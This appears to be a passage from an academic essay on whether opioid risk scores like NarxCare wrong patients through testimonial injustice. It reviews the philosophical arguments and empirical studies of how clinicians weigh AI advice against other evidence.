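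The *NarxCare Product Sheet*, an older advertisement, went further, offering "objective insights into potential drug misuse or abuse" and describing higher Narx Scores as "equating to higher risk and misuse". This is probably the best support for Pozzi's interpretation, since a doctor who takes a high score to mean misuse will naturally doubt a patient who denies it. The current documents present the scores as summaries of the prescriptions a patient has collected, a more accurate description that gives doctors no reason to doubt the patient's word.

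### What trials have measured

*Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that software of this kind can help opioid patients. The trial randomly assigned primary care clinics in three health systems to receive a decision tool or carry on as usual. It covered 10,891 patients who had a recent diagnosis of opioid use disorder, a recent overdose or a high risk score. The tool gave patients and clinicians personalised treatment recommendations.

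| Within 30 days of the first visit | With the tool | Usual care | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Order for naloxone | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.76 (1.14 to 2.72) |
| Order for addiction medication, or referral for treatment | 14.0% | 9.4% | 1.48 (1.05 to 2.08) |

The tool did not change how many patients received a new diagnosis. Patients on addiction medication took it for about the same length of time in both groups, and overdoses and deaths did not differ. Either the extra orders made too little difference, or the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on such rare events.

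This result is hard to compare with the complaints of Kathryn and Adams, because the tool told clinicians what they could offer a patient, whereas a NarxCare score comes without treatment options. The published results also don't cover whether clinicians refused or reduced pain medication, or whether patients felt listened to. The trial shows that identifying people at risk can lead to more treatment, but not whether a score alone leads to more refusals.

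The US veterans' health service uses software called STORM, which displays a patient's risk score together with the reasons for it, suggested precautions and contact details for the patient's other clinicians. McElfresh and colleagues contrast it with NarxCare because the service said in advance what STORM should achieve and ran randomised evaluations of its effects. STORM's developers checked its accuracy across groups and found that its predictions are less accurate for women, older veterans and veterans who are not White.

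A trial now in progress comes closer to testing what a score does by itself. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, by Gellad, Chen and colleagues, describes dividing primary care practices into three groups. Clinicians in the first group continue as usual, those in the second see a flag when a patient has an elevated risk of overdose, and those in the third get the flag and a set of prompts. The software prompts clinicians in the third group for a written reason if they start a new opioid, order a high dose or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, but not if they refuse or stop an opioid.

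The researchers expect results by mid-2027. Comparing the practices that see only the flag with those that carry on as usual should show whether a flag alone changes prescribing. The main outcome is a score out of three for safer prescribing, with one point each for having naloxone, for a low opioid dose and for not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. Patients who receive no opioids automatically get the last two points. What patients say about their pain does not affect the score, so a woman whose doctor saw the flag, stopped her opioids and ordered naloxone would get all three points.

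## Can there be testimonial injustice when no one is prejudiced?

A hypothetical patient, Ruth, has taken the same low dose of an opioid for back pain for six years. Last year her pharmacy kept running out, so she collected her tablets from four pharmacies. When she moves to a new clinic, its software rates her at high risk of misusing the drug, mainly because of the four pharmacies. She tells the doctor that she has never misused it. He doesn't think less of people like Ruth and would treat anyone with her score the same way. But he assumes the software is usually right, so he doesn't ask about the pharmacies and refuses to prescribe the drug.

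The doctor believes Ruth less than the evidence warrants. Under Fricker's definition, this is a testimonial injustice only if the doctor's prejudice caused it, and neither he nor the software is prejudiced. Fricker, as quoted by Hummel (2026) in *Privilege Under Review*, describes prejudice as a judgment that resists counter-evidence because of "some affective investment", roughly an emotional attachment to the belief. Ruth's score resists counter-evidence, since nothing she says can change it, but software has no emotions. Maitra (2010) points out in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that although Fricker also recognises structural prejudice, in which social structures discriminate against a group, she connects testimonial injustice only with the prejudices of individuals.

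Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, accepts that Fricker's framework, as it stands, does not cover such software, and sets out to extend it. A footnote in Pozzi's earlier paper on opioid scores suggests how. There Pozzi writes that testimonial injustice occurs when a doctor disregards testimony for reasons that are "epistemically invalid", and gives prejudice as one example. This definition would cover Ruth's case, but also that of a doctor who misreads the name on a test report, which Fricker would call an innocent error. A definition that does not require prejudice therefore needs another way to tell injustice from error.

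### Prejudice in the data

One answer is that there is prejudice in Ruth's case, but not in the consulting room:

1. People's prejudices can affect the records that developers train a tool on, or the developers' choice of what to count.
2. A doctor who disbelieves a patient because of the tool's output is then disbelieving her partly because of those prejudices.
3. A credibility deficit that results from prejudice is a testimonial injustice, even if the prejudice is not the hearer's own.

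The last premise departs from Fricker but seems reasonable. If a prejudiced receptionist tells the doctor that Ruth is a liar, and he believes it, prejudice has lowered her credibility even though he is not prejudiced himself. Most people would blame the receptionist more than the doctor. With software, thousands of clinicians may play the receptionist's role, because their old notes and diagnoses went into the training data.

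Ruth's score may not involve any prejudice, though. Some people who misuse opioids go to several pharmacies, so a developer could count how many pharmacies a patient uses without thinking badly of anyone. If pharmacies in poor districts run out of medication more often, poor patients will get higher scores. That effect is unfair, but it isn't enough to show prejudice.

Hummel cites evidence of an effect like this. Cochran and colleagues compared one of NarxCare's risk measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. Patients were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain if the software rated them as riskier than the questionnaire did. Sicker people tend to need more prescriptions, so this pattern too could arise without prejudice. A company that knew about it and left the score unchanged would be harder to excuse.

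### Exclusion that nobody decides on

Pozzi's own answer relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 2012 that testimonial exclusion can be structural. Applied to Ruth, the argument is:

1. Institutions can be set up "to exclude people without anyone having to decide to do so".
2. A clinic that acts on risk scores, and has no procedure for hearing a patient's explanation of hers, excludes patients in this way.
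3. Excluding what a patient knows from a decision about her own care wrongs her as a knower, whatever anyone thinks of her.

Fricker's 2007 book already described power that no one in particular exercises. Its example is a social group whose members tend not to vote, although nobody keeps them from the polls. Fricker seems to have since accepted a structural form of testimonial injustice too. An abstract in the programme for the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* describes how the concept began as exclusively "transactional" and grew to include Anderson's structural version. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice as individuals do, because people who cannot get a fair hearing cannot contest how others treat them.

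The structural account fits Ruth's case much better than an explanation based on hidden prejudice. Any doctor at the clinic would have seen the same score and probably made the same decision. Pozzi thinks this makes the software more dangerous than a prejudiced doctor, because an unprejudiced colleague could notice and correct that doctor's decision.

But the third premise is too strong. Before a transfusion, a hospital tests a patient's blood group even if she says she is certain of it. This rule excludes her testimony without anyone deciding to, but it wrongs nobody, because the test is better evidence and a mistake could kill her. For an exclusion to be unjust, it must also be unjustified. Ruth's exclusion is unjustified because she knows why she used four pharmacies and nothing in the score reflects the reason. With this condition added, the argument works, though it now depends on comparing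 Ruth's evidence with the software's.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, add that epistemic injustice depends on unequal power and systemic inequality. A clinic has power over all its patients, so the first condition is met. Ruth's case may not meet the second, unless the negative stereotypes of ill people that Kidd and Carel describe count as a systemic inequality.

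### Informants and sources of information

Fricker holds that testimonial injustice reduces an informant to a mere source of information, a distinction she took from the philosopher Edward Craig. A patient who winces as she sits down is a source of information about her back, and she becomes an informant when she tells her doctor that it hurts.

This suggests another argument about Ruth. If someone can tell you something and you treat her *only* as a source of information, you deny her standing as a knower. The doctor learnt about Ruth from her prescription records and let nothing she said affect his decision, so he treated her only as a source. He therefore wronged her as a knower, whether or not he was prejudiced.

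The argument captures what is insulting about the appointment. Doctors routinely use patients as sources of information, for example when they take blood, and this is fine if they also listen. However, Fricker used the distinction to explain the harm that testimonial injustice does, not to define it. The argument still needs a reason why the doctor had to listen to Ruth, because people constantly ignore one another without injustice.

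Maitra gives a reason in discussing what hearers owe speakers. In one example, a woman reading the news skips an article because its author belongs to a political movement she can't take seriously. She may be judging him by a prejudicial stereotype, but she doesn't wrong him, since she never owed him a hearing. Jurors, however, owe witnesses a hearing, and Maitra argues that jurors who ignore a witness do him an injustice whether they act from prejudice or laziness.

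Like a juror, a doctor has a duty to listen. Ruth came to the clinic to explain what she needed, and she depends on the doctor's decision. If he stops listening when he sees her score, he fails in that duty, whatever his reason. This seems the best account of what went wrong, because it does not require prejudice and does not count honest mistakes as injustices. If he had asked about the pharmacies, phoned the usual one, and heard from a confused assistant that it never ran out, he might still have refused her, but he would have given her the hearing he owed her. Maitra keeps prejudice in the definition of testimonial injustice, so strictly this may be a related wrong that needs its own name.

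### Does Ruth's case need the concept at all?

The charge of epistemic injustice is about why nobody asked Ruth for the information that would have exposed the software's mistake. A false positive alone is not an insult, since every imperfect tool flags some people wrongly. The charge also doesn't depend on the software being wrong. Even if Ruth had been misusing her tablets, the doctor should have asked her about the pharmacies.

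Hummel would decide whether software wrongs patients by first asking whether its output is more accurate than the human judgment it replaces. On that basis, Hummel does apply the charge of epistemic injustice to NarxCare, because it is poorly validated, hard for clinicians to avoid, and liable to override people who have relevant knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with Hummel's own demand that anyone alleging epistemic injustice must show prejudice, or whatever else their account of it requires. Poor accuracy can help show that patients get too little credibility, but not that prejudice is the cause.

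Hummel adds that if a tool were accurate enough, ignoring patients might not be unjust, because they would no longer have relevant knowledge. The comparison, from the philosopher Morten Byskov, is with airline passengers, who care a great deal about how the pilot flies but have little to contribute. Ruth is more like a passenger who can see that an engine is on fire, because she knows about her pharmacy's shortages. A tool could be right about 95% of the patients it flags and still contain no information about those shortages.

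A second explanation of what went wrong is that Ruth did not get her fair share of care. This is true, and it may matter most to her, but Pozzi, like Fricker, treats it as separate from the wrong done to her as a knower. If a colleague had overheard the conversation and written the prescription, the first doctor would still have ignored what she told him.

Knowledge can also be unfairly distributed. Hummel describes a tension that the philosopher David Coady noticed. If a group has unjustly little knowledge of a subject, it may be right to give its members less credibility on it. For example, a clinic might prescribe a cough medicine without telling a patient that it contains codeine, an opioid. When she later says that she takes no opioids, her new doctor is right to doubt it, and the injustice happened earlier, when nobody explained the medicine to her.

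### From the group to the individual

Pozzi objects to inferring something about one patient from data about many. If this objection worked, it would show that Ruth's problem is bad reasoning. Taken strictly, though, it would rule out nearly all diagnosis. A doctor who hears a man describe crushing chest pain thinks of a heart attack because of what such pain has meant in other people. Drug doses also come from trials on other people. Even believing Ruth may involve this kind of inference, if the doctor's reason is that patients who give detailed, checkable explanations are usually honest.

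But Pozzi makes a much better point in objecting to making the inference "without further consideration" of the patient's situation. Ruth belongs to many groups, and the risk differs between them. Suppose that 1,000 patients each used four pharmacies last year and 100 of them misuse their opioids. For 200 of the 1,000, the usual pharmacy had run out, and only 4 of those 200 misuse the drug.

| Group | Patients | Patients who misuse the drug | Risk |
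|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used four pharmacies | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Used four pharmacies because the usual one ran out | 200 | 4 | 2% |

Both percentages are correct, and both come from a population. The doctor should use 2%, but he can't know that Ruth belongs to the smaller group unless he asks her and, ideally, checks with the pharmacy. He was wrong to use the larger group's percentage without looking further.

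A mechanic who relies on the average fault rate for a model of car, and never opens the bonnet, reasons just as badly as the doctor but owes the car nothing. To call the doctor's failure an injustice is to add that the doctor owed Ruth the further inquiry.

### Automation bias or distrust of the patient?

The remaining explanation is automation bias, in which a doctor trusts a decision tool too much. Hummel argues that this is not epistemic injustice by itself, because the doctor need not be prejudiced against the patient.

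To separate the two, suppose that Ruth says nothing about the shortages, but her previous doctor phones and explains them. If the new doctor ignores the call too, he trusts the software too much, no matter who contradicts it. If he believes his colleague but would have dismissed the same explanation from Ruth, he has a lower opinion of her word, and the charge of testimonial injustice becomes much stronger. It is still not conclusive, because the previous doctor has less reason to lie. A fairer comparison would use another patient with the same evidence and the same interest in getting the drug.

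### The exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

Several philosophers and clinicians published commentaries on Pozzi's paper in 2023. In one of them, *PDMP causes more than just testimonial injustice*, Nguyen objected that Pozzi had given too little weight to automation bias, and warned that patients could suffer physical as well as epistemic harm.

Pozzi (2023), in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, agreed about the physical harm but denied that automation bias explains everything. Training might correct a doctor's excessive faith in software, but Pozzi argued that even a sceptical doctor would find the opioid scores extremely hard to override. This is a good reply if the obstacle is the clinic's rules or a fear of investigators. But Pozzi also said that the law requires physicians to "observe" the programmes' recommendations, and the original paper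 described a weaker requirement. Some states make clinicians consult the prescription records, though they can still disagree with the score, while in other states clinicians check the records only when a case looks suspicious.

George Gillett, writing about psychiatry, thought that Pozzi risked idealising medicine without software. According to Pozzi, Gillett's commentary described traditional psychiatric practice as "far from a utopia, free from epistemic injustice". Pozzi replied that the paper had never suggested otherwise, and gave two reasons why software makes a difference. It spreads the same mistake across many patients, who have little chance to correct it, and it leaves doctors with few independent ways to check whether a patient is trustworthy. The first reason shows that software could make the wrong more widespread, but not that it creates a new kind of wrong. The second is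 less convincing for someone like Ruth, whose doctor could have phoned to check.

In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, the most optimistic commentary, Burns argues that nearly all of Pozzi's criticisms also apply to human judgment, and that software is easier to examine. Nobody can reconstruct exactly how a doctor's biases affected a past decision, but researchers can rerun an old record through a formula with one detail changed. Burns calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully as they could reasonably expect to question a person doing the same job, and concedes that the opioid software may not yet meet this standard.

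This is a strong argument for openness, particularly if the worry is prejudice in the data, but it helps Ruth less. Even if the company published every weight in its formula and the tool applied them with perfect consistency, the formula would still have no input for her explanation.

Ferlito and De Proost, in *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice*, note that the debate has taken place mostly in Europe and North America. They propose drawing on Ubuntu, a Southern African concept that emphasises close connections between people. They hope it can reduce the harm by encouraging community involvement and forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should put things right more than who is to blame. This approach suits cases where no one is obviously at fault. Ruth's clinic, for example, might invite patients to help decide what should happen after a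 flag, and make someone responsible for following up their explanations. The proposal concerns how to respond to the problem and does not provide a test of whether an injustice occurred. Pozzi's reply does not discuss it.

### Opaque institutions

Ruth might have mentioned the shortages unprompted if she had known that pharmacies mattered. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, use Carel and Kidd's idea of institutional opacity to explain how hospitals can create this problem. Large, complicated institutions tend to become "resistant to forms of assessment and understanding". Hierarchy, jargon and repeated reorganisation contribute, and decision tools bring in more people to design, buy and operate them.

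A patient in such an institution can't tell which facts would affect a decision, what questions to ask, or whom to ask, so she may leave out the one detail that would have helped her. Her doctor then has only her unsupported denial and gives it little weight, which may be reasonable on the evidence he has, but the institution has made her testimony weaker than it could have been.

Publishing the formula would not be enough to prevent this. Ruth could look up how much each pharmacy adds to her score and still not know whether the doctor, the clinic manager or the state can do anything about it. De Proost and Pozzi argue that patients should be able to hold the hospital itself responsible, even when no staff member is clearly at fault. They also point out that people who distrust a hospital often have to rely on it anyway. A clinic therefore shouldn't take Ruth's return next month as a sign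 that she was satisfied.

Opacity isn't always testimonial injustice. Some opacity is unavoidable in a large hospital, and a confusing hospital may confuse everyone equally. The charge of testimonial injustice is more plausible when staff know that patients keep failing to mention something important and still don't ask about it.

### Putting a number on the unfairness

Most fairness tests for software compare error rates between groups. A tool could pass by wrongly flagging the same share of Black and White patients, even if doctors then ignored everything that flagged patients said. Quaresmini and colleagues therefore propose measuring what they call epistemic deficits:

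deficit = | ideal condition − actual condition |

For testimonial injustice, the deficit is the gap between reliability and credibility. If Ruth's denial is 90% likely to be true and the doctor thinks it is 30% likely, her deficit is 60 percentage points. Quaresmini and colleagues write similar formulas for other wrongs, including treating a person as a mere source of information, where the deficit is the gap between her agency as a knower and the agency the hearer recognises. Credibility can be expressed as a probability, but it is hard to see what unit would measure agency, and they acknowledge that finding valid stand-ins for such quantities is a central challenge.

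They also borrow formulas from economics to describe how a benefit or burden is spread across people. One is the Hoover index, which gives the share of the total that would have to move from people above the average to people below it for everyone to have the same amount. Applied to the credibility deficits of *n* patients, with an average deficit of *m*, it is:

H = ( |d₁ − m| + |d₂ − m| + … + |dₙ − m| ) ÷ (2 × n × m)

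Each *d* is one patient's deficit. The formula divides by 2 because adding up the distances from the average counts every point twice, once where it is surplus and once where it is missing. The table shows three invented clinics with four patients each.

| Clinic | Ruth's deficit | Deficits of the other three | Average | Hoover index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 0, 0, 0 | 15 | 0.75 |
| B | 15 | 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0 |
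| C | 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 |

At clinic A, 45 of the 60 points would have to move for all four patients to have the same deficit, so the index is 0.75. The index distinguishes a clinic that disbelieves one patient from one that slightly underrates everybody. But clinic C gets a perfect score because it disbelieves everyone equally, so anyone using the index would need to look at the average deficit as well.

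Another index measures how far a benefit or burden divides along group lines. Quaresmini and colleagues tested their measures on a simulated social network of 100 users in two groups. Boosting the influence of randomly chosen users made attention more unequal overall than boosting one group did, but boosting one group separated the two groups much more. A hospital could use both kinds of measure to find out whether the patients who are disbelieved are scattered individuals or mostly members of one group, such as those with a psychiatric diagnosis.

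None of the formulas has a term for prejudice, so Clinic A's index would be 0.75 whether Ruth's doctor despised her, trusted the software too much, or had opened another patient's file by mistake. Quaresmini and colleagues say that deficits become epistemic injustice when they are systematic and structured by identity-based prejudice, and that their measurements do not determine what makes the underlying treatment wrong.

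## Do clinicians trust a tool over the evidence in front of them?

Ruth's doctor trusted the software and didn't ask about the pharmacies, so he never saw evidence that it was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors such evidence and recorded whether they used it.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learnt whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they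 took it.

At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
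| Drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the doctors' decisions made the labels look accurate. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, against 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who remembered only how each group had fared would conclude that the AI was right. To notice the mistake, the doctor would have to compare treated patients across the two groups. Errors in an opioid score could go unnoticed in the same way, since doctors who refuse to prescribe to flagged patients never find out how many would have taken their tablets safely.

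The doctors in the second experiment had better evidence. Treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, and the average doctor left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. The doctors still rated the useless drug's effectiveness well above zero, and rated it higher when the label led them to expect more.

It is less clear that the doctors deferred to AI in particular. Vinas and colleagues did not include a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert. In their earlier study, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that were not attributed to AI. People also tend to credit useless remedies when most patients recover anyway. In the first experiment, doctors who thought well of AI were no more likely than others to follow the labels. At the start, the doctors had only the label to go on, so following it then was sensible.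 The experiments show that doctors learn poorly from results when a label has set their expectations, and automation bias is only one possible reason.

### Advice to treat and advice to hold back

In a 2025 study, *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues gave 420 American primary care physicians a written mental health case. Some physicians decided whether to refer a patient with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and others decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Each physician made an initial judgment, saw a randomly chosen AI recommendation, and then decided again.

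| First judgment | AI recommendation | Physicians | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Do not treat | Treat | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 33 | 6 (18%) |
| Treat | Do not treat | 181 | 39 (22%) |
| Treat | Treat | 176 | 8 (5%) |

The head counts in the table are inferred from the percentages and odds ratios that Ryan and colleagues report. Their most striking result, that two thirds of physicians switched to treating when the AI told them to, is based on only 30 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Some physicians also changed their minds when the AI agreed with them, so not every switch was due to its advice. After adjusting for this, a recommendation to treat changed the minds of about 48% of the physicians who disagreed with it, compared with about 17% for a recommendation not to treat.

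Only 8 of the 30 doctors said they would have decided differently without the AI, although 20 had changed their decision after seeing its advice. Doctors may therefore be poor judges of how much a tool influences them. A longer explanation of how the tool worked made no difference to their decisions. The experiment can't show whether the changes were mistakes, because the imaginary patients had no correct treatment.

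Clinicians who use real software also seem to find it more persuasive when it reports a problem than when it reports none. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a survey of 56 clinicians who had fracture-detection software, found that 54 felt more confident when it detected a fracture. Only 32 felt more confident in ruling out a fracture when it detected nothing.

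Clinicians seem less ready to rely on a tool that finds nothing, which is mildly reassuring for a patient who says she is in pain but whose scan is clear. An opioid risk score is different, because a high score is a positive finding that counts against giving the patient what she asks for. None of these studies shows whether doctors would treat a high score like a detected fracture or like advice to hold back.

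Ryan and colleagues suggest that the physicians worried about liability if they declined a treatment the AI recommended. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes similar pressure on a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the specialist has to reassure the patient and document a reason for skipping the biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the tool was right. Like the nurse with the triage score, the specialist might follow the tool without believing it.

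### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

If a tool explained its answer, a doctor might notice when its reasoning was bad. The results of two large experiments seem to conflict on whether this works.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others had advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw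 a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's advice only partly support this.

| Form of advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
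| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. The list of five made them much worse at catching errors, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. The reasoning helped mainly because radiologists accepted correct advice more often. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. But that comparison left out the cases where the format could have mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy.

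Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and listed up to three diagnoses for each. An AI tool then gave a diagnosis, which was right about 80% of the time. Some physicians saw only this prediction, while others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. Unaided, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7.

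Zewe reports in the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. On average they did 8.1 points worse with an explanation, but the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. This interval overlaps with the one for the radiologists, and both are compatible with explanations helping a little, so the two experiments may not conflict.

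The models also produced their explanations differently, which could matter. The radiologists saw diagnoses that GPT-4 had reached through its own reasoning. In the skin experiment, the language model justified another program's diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis was right, and an explanation written this way is less likely to reveal a reason to doubt the answer.

Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient because wrong predictions changed their accuracy by about two points at most. But the physicians were right only one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced his own wrong diagnosis with the tool's wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected. The 623 members of the public in a companion experiment had an easier task, telling melanoma from harmless moles, and were right about 70% of the time without help. When the AI was wrong, their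 accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if they also read an explanation. Training probably protects doctors somewhat, since medical students deferred to the tool more than physicians did on the same photographs, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

It also mattered whether physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Xu and colleagues call physicians deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among those who read written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this as automation bias. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, though. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis only if doctors saw them before forming their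 own view. Early advice may have more influence, whether it helps or harms.

If the doctor goes first, the tool may repeat the doctor's diagnoses. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI as a first or second opinion, examined 58 cases for signs of this. The AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked independently, and in 48% when it was given them. A doctor who writes "probably anxiety" and then consults such a tool may mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent opinion.

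### Ignoring advice that was right

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and early cancers are hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists as they looked for these cancers in 96 videos, with and without AI software that highlights suspicious areas. In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the endoscopist gave the wrong answer although the software was right. In 154 of these, the endoscopist had chosen the wrong answer before seeing the software's and kept it.

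| First answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Changed after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) |
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 (2%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 (6%) |

Endoscopists who disagreed with the software deferred to it about a third of the time, and only slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They were therefore not very good at telling useful from harmful advice. With the software's help, their accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, but the software alone was right 85% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. When asked later why they had disregarded it, they often said only that it "did not feel right".

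The physicians in the skin experiment also left much of the tool's good advice unused, which makes their resistance to its bad advice look less impressive. Even with a tool that was right about 80% of the time, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about a third of cases, though they included it in their top three in about 60%.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* why this is hard to avoid. An algorithm that outperforms doctors must sometimes contradict them, and doctors do not know what to do with information that conflicts with their beliefs.

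*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a Danish experiment that compared how far doctors trust AI with how far they trust a test they know. In it, 372 primary care physicians judged six imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians read each patient's symptoms and medical background, estimated the probability of infection, saw a result, and estimated again. For some physicians the result came from an AI tool, and for others from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine. In the experiment, both had a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, so the physicians should have responded to them identically.

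The physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after seeing a dipstick result, but by 41% less after seeing an AI result. About a third of those who saw AI results hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from AI. Those who ignored the tool tended to say they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. None mentioned liability, possibly because malpractice suits are rare in Denmark.

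In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues asked clinicians to judge cases of advanced cancer. The clinicians gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from another clinician. In these two experiments, an algorithm's advice seems to count for more than a colleague's opinion and less than a familiar test. Neither experiment compared these sources with a patient's word.

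### Where the patient's account fits in

In most of these experiments, the evidence weighed against the tool was a photograph, a scan, a series of recoveries or the doctor's own opinion. Overreliance or distrust in such cases is therefore weak evidence of how a doctor would treat a patient's report. An endoscopist who overrules software because he trusts his own eyes may be just as ready to overrule a patient who he thinks is exaggerating pain.

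The Danish experiment comes closest, because the physicians formed their first estimates largely from symptoms, which doctors usually learn about from patients. Suppose a woman's symptoms lead a doctor to put the probability of infection at 70%. A negative result from a test of this accuracy should divide the odds by three, which lowers the probability to 44%. If the doctor gives his first estimate full weight but responds to the result as these physicians did on average, he lowers the probability to only 56% after a negative AI result, compared with 41% after a negative dipstick. The symptoms kept more of their influence when the result that contradicted them came from AI.

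But the description presented the symptoms as facts, so the physicians didn't have to decide whether to believe the patient. In a clinic, a negative result could also make a doctor doubt that her pain was as bad as she said.

In a later part of Huang and colleagues' experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Some learnt that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick added little or nothing. These physicians should have moved their estimates about 7 points less than those who saw two independent results, but they moved them just as far. Doctors can easily make the same mistake with opioid scores. A doctor who worries about the five prescribers in a patient's record, and then worries more because of a score based partly on those prescribers, has counted them twice. The patient would then need a much stronger explanation to overcome the doubt.

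### Testing a patient's word against a tool

A few changes to the Danish experiment would test directly how much physicians trust a patient's statement. Suppose all the imaginary patients have had urinary infections before and can say whether this feels like another one. The researchers tell the physicians that these answers are as accurate as the dipstick, because 80% of patients with an infection say yes and so do 40% of those without one. Each physician then receives the patient's answer, a dipstick result or an AI result, chosen at random.

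A "yes" should double the odds of infection and a "no" should divide them by three, whether the answer comes from the patient or the dipstick. If physicians responded less to the patient, the difference would directly measure her credibility deficit, which the studies of medical notes could not do.

The researchers would test for displacement by showing other physicians a patient's answer and an AI result that disagree. They would explain that the AI does not use the patient's answer and that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. The table shows what should happen if a physician starts at 50%, and what would happen if one source displaced the other.

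| Patient's answer | AI result | Both counted | Only the AI counted | Only the patient counted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infection | No infection | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| No infection | Infection | 40% | 67% | 25% |

A physician who counts both sources arrives at 40% in either row, because one source doubles the odds and the other cuts them to a third. Estimates near 25% in the first row and 67% in the second would mean that the physician was almost ignoring the patient's answer. The second row is needed because a physician who gives low estimates out of general caution could also reach 25% in the first row.

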